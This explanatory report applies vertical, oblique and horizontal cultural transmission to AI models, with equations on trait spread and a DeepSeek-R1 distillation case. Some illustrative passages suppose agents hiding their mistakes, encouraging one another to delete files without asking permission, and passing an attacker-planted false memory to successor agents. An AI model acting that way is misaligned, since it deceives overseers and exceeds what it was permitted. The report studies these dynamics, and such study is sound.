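# Vertical, Oblique and Horizontal Transmission of Values among AI Systems

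## Cultural transmission and how a language model comes to have values

Cultural transmission is the passing of habits, skills, beliefs and attitudes from one individual to another through learning rather than genes. Researchers call it vertical when children learn from their parents, oblique when they learn from other adults of their parents' generation, and horizontal when they learn from people of their own generation. Researchers developed these categories for humans, but AI systems also acquire tendencies from people and from one another. Developers build new language models from older ones, train them on text that people wrote, and let them exchange messages with other models while they work.

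The Stanford geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman set out the scheme at book length in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981). They applied the tools of population genetics (mutation, selection, random drift) to things people learn, from languages to social customs.

### Where the terms came from

Shen and Feldman (2021), in *Cultural versus biological inheritance*, recount that the work began in an argument about race and intelligence. The educational psychologist Arthur Jensen and the Stanford engineering professor William Shockley held that genes largely determine intelligence, and that genetic differences therefore explain the gap in measured intelligence between Black and white Americans. They relied on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait associated with genetic differences, which researchers estimated from how closely relatives resemble one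 another. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman replied in 1973 with a mathematical model in which the parents' own traits directly influence the child's. In that model, a trait can look highly heritable even though the children learned it.

The two men called non-genetic transmission vertical when it comes from parents, oblique when it comes from others of the parents' generation, and horizontal when it comes from the learner's own cohort. The terms came from epidemiology, according to the textbook chapter *Vertical and horizontal transmission*. An infection travels vertically when a mother passes it to her child in the womb or at birth, and horizontally when it passes between people who are not parent and child, as influenza does in an office. The chapter also notes that human genes travel only vertically, while a habit or an opinion can take any of the routes.

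In the Stanford News interview *Q&A with Stanford's Marcus Feldman on the extension of biology through culture*, Feldman said that people tend to get religious attitudes and political preferences from their parents, and tastes in books, entertainment, food and clothes from their peers. He gave teachers as an example of older people, other than parents, from whom people learn.

*Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* (Tamariz, Walker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of oblique transmission. In one-to-many transmission, a single teacher or celebrity influences many learners. In many-to-one transmission, a whole community that agrees on its religion or politics influences each young person in it.

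### Why the route should matter

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman separated the routes because each one should change a population at a different speed and leave a different amount of variety in it. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) describes one of their two 1973 models, in which a trait passes either from a parent or from random members of the group. The model tracked how the trait's average and variation changed as the balance between the two sources shifted. Later researchers have mostly adopted the expectations that accompanied the equations.

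Traits that children learn from their parents should change slowly and remain varied. In these models, a child has at most two parents, both of whom acquired their customs a generation earlier, and one family's customs don't dilute another's. Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and colleagues (1982) even wrote in *Theory and Observation in Cultural Transmission* that transmission within the family "guarantees" high stability and high variation, both within and between groups.

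New ideas and habits should spread quickly among peers. A slang word can cross a school in a term without any parent having heard it, because it doesn't have to wait for a new generation and each pupil can copy dozens of others. *Vertical and horizontal transmission* attributes the speed largely to the number of people a learner can copy. The review *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills* reports that some theorists have inferred from this that learning from parents suits a stable environment, where old information stays good, while learning from peers suits a changing one.

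A single influential teacher should be able to change a whole group quickly, and the next teacher can change it again. Change should be slower when the members of a group all apply the same pressure to a learner, which anthropologists call concerted transmission. Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers*, give the example of the Hadza of Tanzania, who mock children in public when they fail to share. Such pressure should make the members of a group alike, keep neighbouring groups different, and give innovations little chance of spreading. Conformity differs in that the learner, rather than the group, decides what to learn, and copies whatever is most common. Hewlett and colleagues expect both to make a group more uniform, but they rate conformity as more open to change, since a learner who copies the majority will also copy a new majority.

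These expectations hold only to the extent that the labels track what actually affects cultural change. An aunt counts as an oblique source, yet she probably teaches much the same things as the mother. Hewlett and colleagues therefore split the oblique and horizontal routes into learning from kin and learning from people outside the family, and suggest that only the outsiders are likely to introduce much that is new. Generations also overlap in real life, as the tutorial *Vertical and horizontal cultural transmission* acknowledges, so it can be hard to distinguish an elder from a peer. The study *Context congruence* notes that many researchers now use "vertical" for both vertical and oblique transmission, and it does the same because it focuses on the contrast between experts and peers. The merged category is much less useful for studying the speed of change, since it includes both a parent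 with two children and a broadcaster with two million listeners.

### The difficulty of finding out who taught whom

The obvious way to test the scheme is to see whom people resemble. For their 1982 paper, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues surveyed Stanford students, their parents and their friends. Tamariz and colleagues report that the correlation between students and parents was 0.57 for religion and 0.32 for politics, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlations between students and their friends were between 0.05 and 0.20. These results fit the idea that families hand down religion and politics.

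Tamariz and colleagues list other reasons why two people may agree even if neither influenced the other. Parents and children share genes. People choose friends who already think as they do, which sociologists call homophily. Families and friends live in the same town and see the same news. The researchers repeated the survey with 1,905 Australian students and some 4,000 of their relatives and friends, and used statistical models that estimate the parents' and the friends' contributions at the same time. Parents still clearly passed on religiosity, politics, environmentalism and health habits, but had much less influence on music, reading and media use. Left-wing views and non-religiosity came mainly from influences outside family and friends.

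Researchers can also ask people how they learned something, or observe them learning. The two methods can give very different results. Hewlett and colleagues reanalysed one study of each kind. In the first, 421 adults of the Tsimane', a people of lowland Bolivia, recalled in interviews how they had each acquired several dozen skills. The men attributed 45.5 per cent of their skills to their parents and the women 53.3 per cent. In the second, researchers observed 50 children and adolescents of the Aka, foragers of the Central African Republic. Parents accounted for 14.1 per cent of the observed learning in middle childhood and 14.4 per cent in adolescence. Other children accounted for more than half in middle childhood, and adults from outside the family were the largest single source by adolescence.

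These are different peoples, so some of the gap may be real. But results for the Aka themselves had been very different when researchers relied on interviews. In a 1986 study, Aka interviewees attributed 84.5 per cent of transmission to parents and grandparents together. *Memory, innovation and vertical learning*, a more recent paper, still cites that study for the claim that biological parents pass on over 80 per cent of Aka cultural traits, though it adds that such estimates are disputed.

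Hewlett and colleagues offer several reasons for the discrepancy. Adults' recollections cover their whole lives, including infancy, when parents do most of the teaching; among Aka infants, observers credited parents with 71.4 per cent of teaching episodes. Adults may also answer according to who is supposed to teach a skill. Observers usually watch a child for four to eight hours during the day, so they miss whatever parents pass on at night. Neither method gives the true share, and an estimate of the parental contribution is hard to interpret without knowing the method used and the age studied.

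### How developers make a language model, and what happens when it runs

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. To write an answer, the program picks a token in line with the probabilities, adds it to the text, and calculates again. The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, which are numbers stored in the model. A large model has many billions of weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

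The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer gathers a vast body of text, most of it by human authors, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a 50 per cent chance, and about 4.6 if it gave it a 1 per cent chance. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and this repeats over trillions of tokens.

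Pretraining can give a model opinions without anyone writing them in. Suppose a passage begins "He read his daughter's diary, which was". To predict the rest well, the model must learn how people usually judge such an act, and how that judgement differs between a novel and a parenting manual. The product of pretraining, a base model, therefore reflects many human attitudes, often contradictory ones. A base model is awkward to use as an assistant. It may answer a question, or it may add five more, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

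Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The developer may train it on sample conversations that show the desired conduct. The developer may also have it produce several answers to one request, have human raters or another model score them, and adjust the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers do choose values on purpose at this stage, for instance by rewarding honesty about uncertainty or a refusal to help with a crime. They can also instil tendencies they never chose. For example, training will make flattery more likely if raters prefer flattering answers.

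Distillation is another way to train a model. The developer collects the outputs of an existing model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, to imitate them. The student may learn from the teacher's finished text or from the full set of probabilities the teacher assigns to possible tokens at each step, which carries more information. Developers use distillation to make small, cheap models that behave much like large ones, and to pass abilities from one model to its successor. A model generation is the interval between one trained model and the successor built from it.

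After training ends, the weights stay fixed. The developer copies them to many machines, and a million conversations may run on the same weights without changing them. A company can later train on those conversations, but that is a new round of training and produces a different model.

The context, which is the text the model has before it when it answers, varies from one conversation to the next. It includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, any documents the user supplies, and the model's own earlier replies. Every token the model produces depends on all of this text, so a few sentences can change its conduct at once. The effect ends with the conversation unless something saves the text that caused it, whereas a person who hears a good argument may remember it for life.

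Many software products save notes about a user and insert them into later contexts, so the model seems to remember the user even though its weights have not changed. This practice extends to agents, which are models that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that they can search, edit files or write to other agents. Several agents may use a shared memory, a store of notes or files that each of them can read and write across sessions, so what one agent writes can influence what another does days later.

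A model's tendency can come from its weights or from text in its context. Training puts a tendency in the weights, where every copy of the model has it until someone trains the model again. A tendency that comes from text can appear in seconds, but it affects only the models that read the text and lasts as long as the text keeps appearing in their context.

### What counts as a value

In this report, a value is a system's lasting tendency to favour some outcomes, opinions or ways of acting over others. Researchers measure values by what the system says or does. A system includes the model's weights and any notes that the software saves and feeds back to the model. "Trait" is a broader term for any tendency that one system can pass to another, including harmless quirks such as a fondness for a particular animal.

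Researchers measure a model's values in a few ways. They ask it questions from opinion surveys and compare its answers with the public's. They offer it pairs of outcomes and record which one it picks. They also give it tasks in which two aims conflict, such as finishing on time and reporting a mistake, and count how often it takes each course. This last method most resembles the way an anthropologist follows children around to observe them. Its results can differ from the survey results, since a model may endorse candour in a questionnaire but hide an error in its work.

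The definition's most demanding requirement is that a value be lasting. If a language model argues for a tax cut because a user told it to play a conservative senator, that does not show that it holds a value, since the next user may ask it to play a socialist. A careful test therefore repeats a question in new conversations, rewords it, and reorders the possible answers, since order alone can change the model's choice. The result is usually a rate, such as picking one side in 70 out of 100 conversations. The simplest models of cultural evolution treat a trait as either present or absent, so applying them to AI requires either choosing a cut-off or working with the rate itself.

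This leaves open whether a language model holds a value as a person does, with conviction or with anything at stake, but the definition applies either way. Researchers who study human culture have taken a similar approach. In the 1982 survey, about half of the 38 questions were about what people did, such as whether they went to church, and the other half were about what they thought.

Measuring a model's values does not show where they came from, a problem that also arises in the human studies. Two models may give the same answers because one learned from the other, or only because both trained on the same websites. Asking a model where it got a view is less reliable than asking a Tsimane' adult, because the model usually has no record of its training to consult and its reply is another prediction of plausible text. But unlike anthropologists studying children, researchers can train two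 copies of a model from the same starting weights, change only the text one of them is trained on, and compare the results.

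## Who counts as parent, elder and peer among AI systems

A language model's parents are harder to identify than a person's, because its weights may come from one older model, its training examples from another, and many of the opinions in both from people who wrote on the internet. Anyone who applies Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's scheme to AI has to decide which of these sources to call a parent.

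### Earlier work on AI and cultural evolution

Research on AI and cultural evolution has mostly been about what people learn from machines. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, argue that AI is changing how new cultural variants arise, how they pass between individuals, and which survive. One of their examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, but they suddenly got better after that match, partly because players began to find new moves of their own.

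Brinkmann and colleagues describe chatbots as a new kind of source from which people learn. A chatbot stores knowledge as a book does, but it can also answer questions and teach. It could therefore help keep a dying language in use, but it could also spread the prejudices in its training text, such as assumptions about whether a nurse is a man or a woman.

In this account, machines are also learners, and they learn chiefly from humans. The paper compares people who rate a model's answers during training to teachers who pick out a student's better solutions. It gives much less space to what machines learn from one another. It predicts that future models will train on a mixture of human and machine text, and it warns of model collapse, in which repeated training on machine output narrows a model's range to very few traits. It does not address whether a model learns differently from its direct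 predecessor, from an unrelated model, and from an agent working alongside it. It cites Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's book but never uses its categories of vertical, oblique and horizontal transmission. Of the later papers that draw on this framework, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) concentrates on human culture, while *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) raises the question of how value systems evolve.

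Few papers explicitly apply the three terms to AI systems. Gong (2010), in *Exploring the Roles of Horizontal, Vertical, and Oblique Transmissions in Language Evolution*, simulated all three routes among artificial agents that develop a language, long before today's language models. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) uses "vertical" for experiments in which each generation consists of a single neural network. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) reverses normal usage by calling the passage of genes from parent to child "horizontal". *Code Is the Body* (2026) describes a similar scheme under other names, in which software agents can adopt recent changes from a declared parent or learn a skill from any agent they trust.

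### The channels

Vertical transmission among AI systems occurs when values pass from a model to a successor built from it. A developer can copy the older model's weights and continue training them, so the successor starts with all of the older model's tendencies, including any that nobody has noticed. The developer can also have the older model write training examples for the successor or grade its answers. A grade carries less information than a written example because it only ranks answers the successor produced, but grades on many thousands of answers can still push the successor toward the kinds of answers the grader rates highly.

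Oblique transmission comes from older sources other than the parent model. For a language model, these are mainly the people who wrote its pretraining text. They resemble the strangers from whom, according to the tutorial *Vertical and horizontal cultural transmission*, people learn through books and the internet. Unrelated older models also contribute, because their answers end up on web pages that developers later collect. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Outputs?* reports that research has focused mostly on models that train on their own outputs, and much less on models that train on the outputs of others.

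Horizontal transmission takes place between models or agents that exist at the same time. Agents can message one another, or read and edit the same files. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world of language-model agents, shared files helped the agents accumulate norms and institutions when the environment also put the agents under pressure and limited their cognitive abilities. Developers can also merge the weights of two trained models, though it is debatable whether this is horizontal. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) treats the merged models as parents of one child.

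### A model with two companies behind it

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It also released some smaller models, among them DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, which comes in four sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains that the company made these by taking existing Qwen models from Alibaba, another Chinese company, and training them further on about 800,000 examples.

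Roughly 600,000 of the examples were worked solutions to problems, mostly in mathematics and programming. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. The paper says that DeepSeek generated the examples with R1. According to its appendix, however, an unfinished version of R1 wrote the worked solutions, and some of the other examples came from data that DeepSeek had used to train an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

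The finished model therefore got its weights from Alibaba and its training answers from DeepSeek, and the weights already reflected the human text on which Alibaba had trained them. Which of these sources is the parent depends on the rule:

| What makes a source the parent | Qwen | DeepSeek-R1 | Human authors of Qwen's training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| It supplied the weights | Parent | Elder | Elders |
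| It supplied the training answers | Elder | Parent | Elders |
| It came from the same developer | Elder | Parent | Elders |
| It supplied the most text | Elder | Elder | Parents |
| The developer built the model from its weights or its outputs | Parent | Parent | Elders |

Researchers already use different rules for what counts as a parent. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) counts further training of a parent's saved weights, reuse of data and reuse of a model's design as inheritance. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, the parent is the model whose outputs train the child. The basic version of the paper's theoretical model leaves out Qwen, because the child's behaviour depends only on the samples it receives.

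The amount of text from each source would be a poor guide to a model's parentage. DeepSeek's examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, or some 4.3 billion in total. The company pretrained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 3,000 times as many. If Alibaba used anything like that amount for Qwen, human authors would be the parents by a huge margin. The same would be true of almost every language model, so the rule would not distinguish one model's ancestry from another's.

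The last rule in the table, under which a model can have two parents, fits DeepSeek's test results best. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, the 32-billion-weight distilled Qwen model solved 72.6 per cent of problems on a single attempt. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen base model of the same size by trial and error for more than 10,000 steps, without R1's examples. That model solved only 47.0 per cent, so R1's outputs evidently helped a good deal. The starting weights probably mattered too. After training on the same examples, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 55.5 per cent, while a slightly larger model from Meta's Llama family scored 50.4. That gap is small, and the Llama model did slightly better on a programming test. These tests measure ability and do not show which source contributed more to the model's values, but they are a reason not to rule out either source in advance.

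A model counts as a parent through its outputs only if the developer chose to train on them. Otherwise, every model whose answers appear on the web would be a parent of the models trained on web pages. DeepSeek reports that it pretrained DeepSeek-V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, which it says it did not include on purpose. OpenAI's models therefore count as elders of DeepSeek-V3, whereas R1 is a parent of the distilled models because DeepSeek chose it as their teacher. This test depends on the developer's intent, and outsiders often have only the developer's word for that.

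A value can also reach a model by more than one route. Suppose the distilled model favours free speech because people argued for it in Qwen's training text. The value passed obliquely from those people to Qwen, then vertically from Qwen to the distilled model, as a child may learn from her mother something the mother read in a newspaper. If R1 also favours free speech, the value could have come from either parent.

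### Objections to the comparison

A value has to last, and a message's effect on a language model normally ends with the conversation. Agents may still pass values to their peers, because software can save what they write. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that hand their stored memories to successor agents, so a false memory that an attacker plants in one may influence later ones. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes goals that reached later agents through old posts on a shared message board. Developers can also train the next model on what agents have learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) likens this to Lamarckian evolution, in which parents pass on characteristics they acquired during their lives. A habit that began among peers would then reach the new model vertically.

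The objection still holds for any influence that nobody saves or trains into a model. *Cultural Evolution of Cognitive Tools in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Hallgren, 2025) includes a similar effect in a theoretical model of agents that share tools. Its equation has a decay rate, so a tool becomes rarer if agents do not actively maintain it. Experiments can measure how long an influence lasts in practice.

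Saved notes also complicate the labels. If an agent reads a note that another agent with the same weights wrote a week earlier, the two are still peers because no model generation has passed. If the company then installs a new model and gives it the old notes, the notes pass to a new generation without any training, and they work more like an elder's writings.

Critics can also object that developers choose what a model inherits, which makes developers more like dog breeders than parents. DeepSeek kept only worked solutions with correct answers, and discarded reasoning that mixed languages or ran to long paragraphs. It also made R1 say "I" more often than its experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid the first person while it reasoned. DeepSeek believed that users would find a first-person style more engaging, so it had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning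 to be more conversational, and then had a language model rewrite more of it in the same way.

In human culture, too, schools choose what to teach and churches decide which texts to treat as scripture. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* notes that cultural evolution, unlike genetic evolution, often involves selection and design by intelligent agents. Developers also control only part of what they pass on. A filter for correct and readable mathematics does not screen out attitudes that come along with it. Developers don't fully control which models leave the most descendants, either. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* points out that models with high test scores attract more users, and that more developers then build on them.

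Developer choice weakens the prediction that vertically transmitted traits are stable. Customs passed down in families change slowly, partly because nobody can change what all families teach at the same time. A developer, however, can alter a whole line of models in one round of training. A value may still last for many model generations if the developer wants to keep it or has never noticed it.

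Model generations also overlap, as human ones do. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 started from the same base model, so they are something like siblings. But V3 acted as a parent too, because it helped train R1. DeepSeek used V3 to tidy up R1's early training examples and to compare pairs of answers, then used 66,000 of those comparisons to train the program that scored R1's answers for helpfulness. Both models were available after January 2025, so anyone could also have had them talk to each other as peers.

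The answer is to label each act of transmission separately. V3 is a parent when its judgements help train R1, and a peer when the two exchange messages. This works as long as training and use are separate stages, but it would be much harder to apply to a model whose weights kept changing during use.

The length of a generation matters when comparing how fast values spread. A human generation lasts about 25 years, but DeepSeek released R1 about a month after V3. The shared base model made this unusually short gap easier to achieve. Even if vertical transmission is slow when counted in generations, it could carry a value through a company's whole range of models within a year or two.

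## Mathematical models of how fast a trait spreads

A learner may copy two sources or hundreds, once in its life or every day. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's 1981 equations let researchers calculate how much these differences affect how fast a trait spreads. The tutorial *Vertical and horizontal cultural transmission* gives a simplified version that needs only school algebra.

### Learning from two parents

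Suppose a trait has two variants, A and B. For an AI system, A might be a habit of reporting its own mistakes and B a habit of hiding them. A share p of the population has A, and the remaining 1-p has B. Each child has two parents picked at random from the previous generation. If both parents have the same variant, the child gets it. If they differ, the child gets A with probability 1/2 + s_v/2, where s_v is the bias in vertical transmission. The child is then equally likely to get either variant when s_v is 0, always gets A when it is 1, and always gets B when it is -1.

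Both parents have A with probability p². They differ with probability 2p(1-p), because either the mother or the father may be the one with A. The share of children with A, written p', is therefore

p' = p² + 2p(1-p)(1/2 + s_v/2)

which simplifies to

p' = p + p(1-p)s_v

The bias has an effect only when parents differ, so A spreads slowly when it is rare, fastest when half the population has it, and slowly again when nearly all of it does. If A starts at 1 per cent and the bias is 0.1, A's share rises in the first generation by 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.00099, or about a tenth of a percentage point. A passes 50 per cent after 48 generations, which would take about 1,200 years in humans.

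The trait spreads even more slowly when people pair up with partners who share their variant. If a fraction a of couples form this way, the gain shrinks to p(1-p)s_v(1-a). When a is 1, both partners in every couple have the same variant, so the trait's frequency stays the same however strong the bias is.

This makes the equation hard to apply to AI, because a model built from a single older model has no second parent who could disagree with the first. In this version, its line would never change. The full 1981 equations also allow a child to differ from two parents who agree, a case the tutorial leaves out for simplicity. That case can represent a developer's decision to train a tendency into or out of a successor. The bias s_v fits better where a model has two parents, as DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models do, and training tends to favour one parent's variant over the other's.

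### Learning from several peers

In the tutorial's horizontal model, children first get a variant from their parents and then each observe n randomly chosen members of their own generation. If at least one of those peers has A, a child with B switches to A with probability s_h, the horizontal bias. A child with A keeps it.

Here p' is the share with A before the children observe one another, and p'' is the share afterwards. Any one peer lacks A with probability 1-p', and all n lack it with probability (1-p')^n. The chance that at least one has it is 1-(1-p')^n, so

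p'' = p' + (1-p')s_h(1-(1-p')^n)

If s_v is 0, parents pass on the existing mixture unchanged, and only peers change the frequency of A. With A at 1 per cent and five peers, the chance of meeting at least one peer with A is about 0.049. With a bias of 0.1, the gain is 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.049, or about 0.00485, nearly five times the vertical gain. A passes 50 per cent after 14 generations instead of 48.

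If n is 1, the horizontal equation reduces to the vertical one, so A spreads faster among peers in this model only because each learner observes more of them. The textbook chapter *Vertical and horizontal transmission* reaches a similar result with a slightly different rule, under which each peer who has A gives the learner a separate 10 per cent chance of switching to it. Two peers then spread A about as fast as two parents whose children choose A 60 per cent of the time when the parents differ, and five peers spread it faster.

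The extra peers matter most while A is rare. With a bias of 0.1 on either route, one generation adds the following:

| Share that already has A | Gain from two parents | Gain from five peers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 points | 0.49 points |
| 10% | 0.90 points | 3.69 points |
| 50% | 2.50 points | 4.84 points |
| 90% | 0.90 points | 1.00 points |

Once most of the population has A, nearly everyone meets it even with fewer peers, so a fifth peer adds little. A passes 99 per cent after 52 generations with five peers and after about 92 through parents alone. Of the 40 generations saved, 34 come before A reaches half the population. If the same holds for AI agents, contact with many peers would greatly help to establish a new value but would do much less to spread it to the last agents without it.

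The comparison also favours peers because they can convert a child from B to A but never from A to B. The tutorial acknowledges that readers may find this unfair to vertical transmission. The assumption is doubtful for language models, since one message can undo the effect of another. If agents switched equally easily in both directions, A would not tend to spread.

### When training favours one value and peers another

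Parents and peers may also favour different variants. The tutorial gives the example of smoking, which parents discourage and peers encourage. It sets s_v to -0.2, so parents favour B, and s_h to 0.1, so peers favour A. In the model, one couple in ten pairs up because they share a variant, and each child observes five peers.

The share of the population with A rises from 1 per cent and levels off at about 61 per cent. The equations give a final share of 60.6 per cent, and a shortcut formula that treats n as very large gives 61.7 per cent. Twenty simulated populations of 10,000 individuals averaged 61.3 per cent after 150 generations.

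The mixture is stable because each variant gains when it is rare. When very few individuals have A, the parents' bias cuts its share by about 18 per cent per generation, but contact with five peers then raises it by about half. When nearly everyone has A, peers convert a tenth of the remaining B individuals, but the parents' bias more than offsets this by increasing B's share by about 18 per cent. At the balance point, the vertical step lowers A from 60.6 to 56.3 per cent and the horizontal step raises it back to 60.6.

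Suppose training favours agents that ask permission before deleting files, while agents that work together encourage one another to delete them without asking. If the same numbers applied, neither habit would ever disappear. A tester would find that 56 per cent of agents deleted files without asking when newly trained, and 61 per cent did so after working together.

Stronger training might change the proportions of the two habits without eliminating either. The effective strength of the training bias is s_v(1-a), which is -0.18 in this example. Both habits persist if this value is between about -0.11 and -0.33. If the bias were weaker than this range, the peers' habit would take over completely, and if it were stronger, that habit would die out.

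### Why peers are faster, and when they are not

In the tutorial, peers influence one another only once per generation, but real peers meet far more often. Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman (2011), in *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models*, trace the common claim that horizontal transmission is faster to this difference. If generations don't overlap, members of the same generation can copy one another many times, while parents pass on a trait only once. Fourteen rounds of copying among peers could then take two weeks instead of fourteen generations.

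Aoki and colleagues studied overlapping generations with the Moran model, a standard tool of population genetics in which individuals are replaced one at a time. The population always has N members. At each step a newcomer copies the variant of a randomly chosen member, and then one of the N existing members dies at random. If i members have variant A, the newcomer adopts it with probability i/N. The number with A rises by one with probability i(N-i)/N² and falls by one with the same probability.

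These probabilities are the same whether the newcomer learns from a parent or from anyone else, provided that everyone is equally fertile. The model does not distinguish between learning from elders and learning from peers, because it has no separate generations. In a population of 25, a neutral innovation that starts with one individual has a 4 per cent chance of reaching everyone, and takes 24 generations on average when it does, whether people learn it from parents or from others.

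The number of sources still does. Aoki and colleagues also considered newcomers who observe several members and adopt the innovation if any of them has it. With two members to observe, the innovation's chance of reaching everyone rises from 4 to 53 per cent, and the average time falls from 24 generations to 6.4. With five, the figures are 84 per cent and 4.2 generations. (The paper's models of a single teacher and of conformist learners give very different speeds.)

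*Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* (2017) compares five modes of transmission for traits that bring no advantage. The mode made the most difference when individuals interacted often and new variants arose frequently.

AI systems can fit either picture. A company that trains a model, runs it for six months and then trains a successor has separate generations. Its agents may exchange thousands of messages during those six months, so repeated copying does have an advantage there. But a company may also start and stop agents continually and have each one read a shared file once, when it starts. That is closer to the Moran model, and it would hardly matter whether older agents or contemporaries wrote the file. How often an agent reads and how many sources it reads are more useful for predicting the speed than whether those sources count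 as elders or peers.

Unlike the two equations, which assume a population so large that chance averages out, the Moran model includes chance. In the equations, any bias toward A eventually spreads it to everyone. In a population of 25, A usually disappears even if it has a slight advantage. If individuals with B die about 2 per cent more often than those with A, A's probability of reaching everyone rises only from 4 to 5 per cent. Chance can likewise outweigh a slight advantage in any study of a few dozen AI models.

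### How much of the change reaches the next model

In the human models, a child who picks up a habit from friends later passes it on as a parent. A language model does not do this automatically, because its conversations leave its weights unchanged. One extra parameter can represent the difference. Let c, the carry-over, be the share of the change during use that enters the next model's training. If p is the share of newly started agents with the trait, and P is the share after the agents have influenced one another, the next model's agents start at

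p + c(P - p)

The next generation inherits nothing that agents learned from one another if c is 0, and all of it if c is 1, which is what the 1981 equations assume for humans. If a developer trains the successor on a filtered selection of old transcripts, c might be between 0 and 1. The formula also assumes that training reproduces the proportions in its data, though real training may exaggerate or weaken them.

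In an illustrative calculation, the trait starts at 1 per cent, peers have a bias of 0.1, each agent observes five others per round, and ten rounds take place before the next model arrives. Training favours neither variant. By the end of the first model's use, 28 per cent of agents have the trait.

| Carry-over (c) | Share at the start of the first successor | Share at the start of the second | First successor that starts above 50% |
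|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | None |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 8.0% | Twelfth |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 39.7% | Third |
| 1 | 28.0% | 73.4% | Second |

With no carry-over, the trait spreads quickly by horizontal transmission, from 1 to 28 per cent during each model's use, but then drops back. A company that tested only new models would hardly notice the trait, even though it would be common among working agents. With a carry-over of even one tenth, the starting share eventually rises above half, but this takes twelve successors, or six years if a new model is released every six months.

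Carry-over matters even more if training works against the trait. In the earlier case of opposed pressures, with one round of peer influence per generation, 61 per cent of agents have the peers' variant at the end of each round if everything carries over. If only half of the peers' effect carries over, the figure falls to about 12 per cent. Below a carry-over of about 0.44, the variant dies out, because each round of training removes more than contact between agents restores. Under these equations, a developer could therefore reduce an unwanted habit far more than proportionally by keeping some of the affected transcripts out of training.

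### Parents against other elders in a changing world

In all the equations derived so far, A spreads because learners prefer it. A trait can also spread because individuals who have it leave more offspring, and then learning from people other than parents slows it down. Ram, Liberman and Feldman (2019), in *Vertical and oblique cultural transmission fluctuating in time and in space*, give an equation for this case. A child copies a parent with probability ρ (the Greek letter rho) and a random adult of the parents' generation with probability 1-ρ. Individuals with A have 1+s offspring for every one that individuals with B have. With p again as the share with A,

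p' = ρp(1+s)/(1+sp) + (1-ρ)p

The term 1+sp is the average number of offspring, and dividing by it turns the numbers of children into shares. If p is 0.01, s is 0.1 and every child copies a parent, A gains about 0.00099, almost the same as in the first vertical equation. If only one child in ten copies a parent, the gain is a tenth of that. If no child does, A gains nothing, because children who copy random adults are no more likely to copy an adult with a larger family. Ram and colleagues describe oblique learning as masking part of the population from selection.

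Vertical transmission can be the faster route, depending on why a trait succeeds. If agents readily copy a value from one another, having more sources to copy from speeds its spread. If a value spreads because developers prefer to build successors from models that have it, the spread depends on those successors resembling their parents, and human-written text that makes them less similar will slow it down.

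Changes in the environment may also alter which variant does better. An earlier paper, *Evolution of vertical and oblique transmission under fluctuating selection* (Ram, Liberman and Feldman, 2018), models a gene that determines how often children learn from their parents, and examines which version of the gene spreads as conditions alternately favour A and B. When the periods were short, selection worked against versions that increased learning from parents. Ram's slides on the same work, *Vertical & Oblique Transmission under Fluctuating Selection* (2017), give results for different period lengths. If conditions reverse every generation, evolution tends to reduce learning from parents. With longer periods, the stable rate of learning from parents is above 0.4, and slowly changing or constant environments favour it.

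When the favored variant changes rapidly, parents are poor guides because the most successful ones have the variant that is about to become a handicap. They also have the most children, so vertical learning makes the other variant rarer just before it becomes useful again. A random adult is less likely than a parent to have the recently favored variant.

Ram and colleagues found that the evolutionarily stable rate of vertical learning generally differs a good deal from the rate that maximises the population's average success over time. By analogy, competition among AI developers might not lead them to the best balance between inheriting from the previous model and learning from other sources.

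Alternating conditions can also keep both variants in the population, whereas under constant conditions the favoured one eventually takes over. The 2019 paper shows that this still holds when the rate of vertical learning changes along with the conditions, but only within limits. Suppose half of children copy their parents when conditions favour A, conditions switch every generation, and the favoured variant brings 10 per cent more offspring. Both variants are sure to survive only if between about 47.6 and 52.4 per cent of children copy their parents when conditions favour B. Below that range, B benefits too little from the periods that favour it, and A can take over. If the favoured variant brought twice as many offspring, the range would widen to between 33 and 67 per cent.

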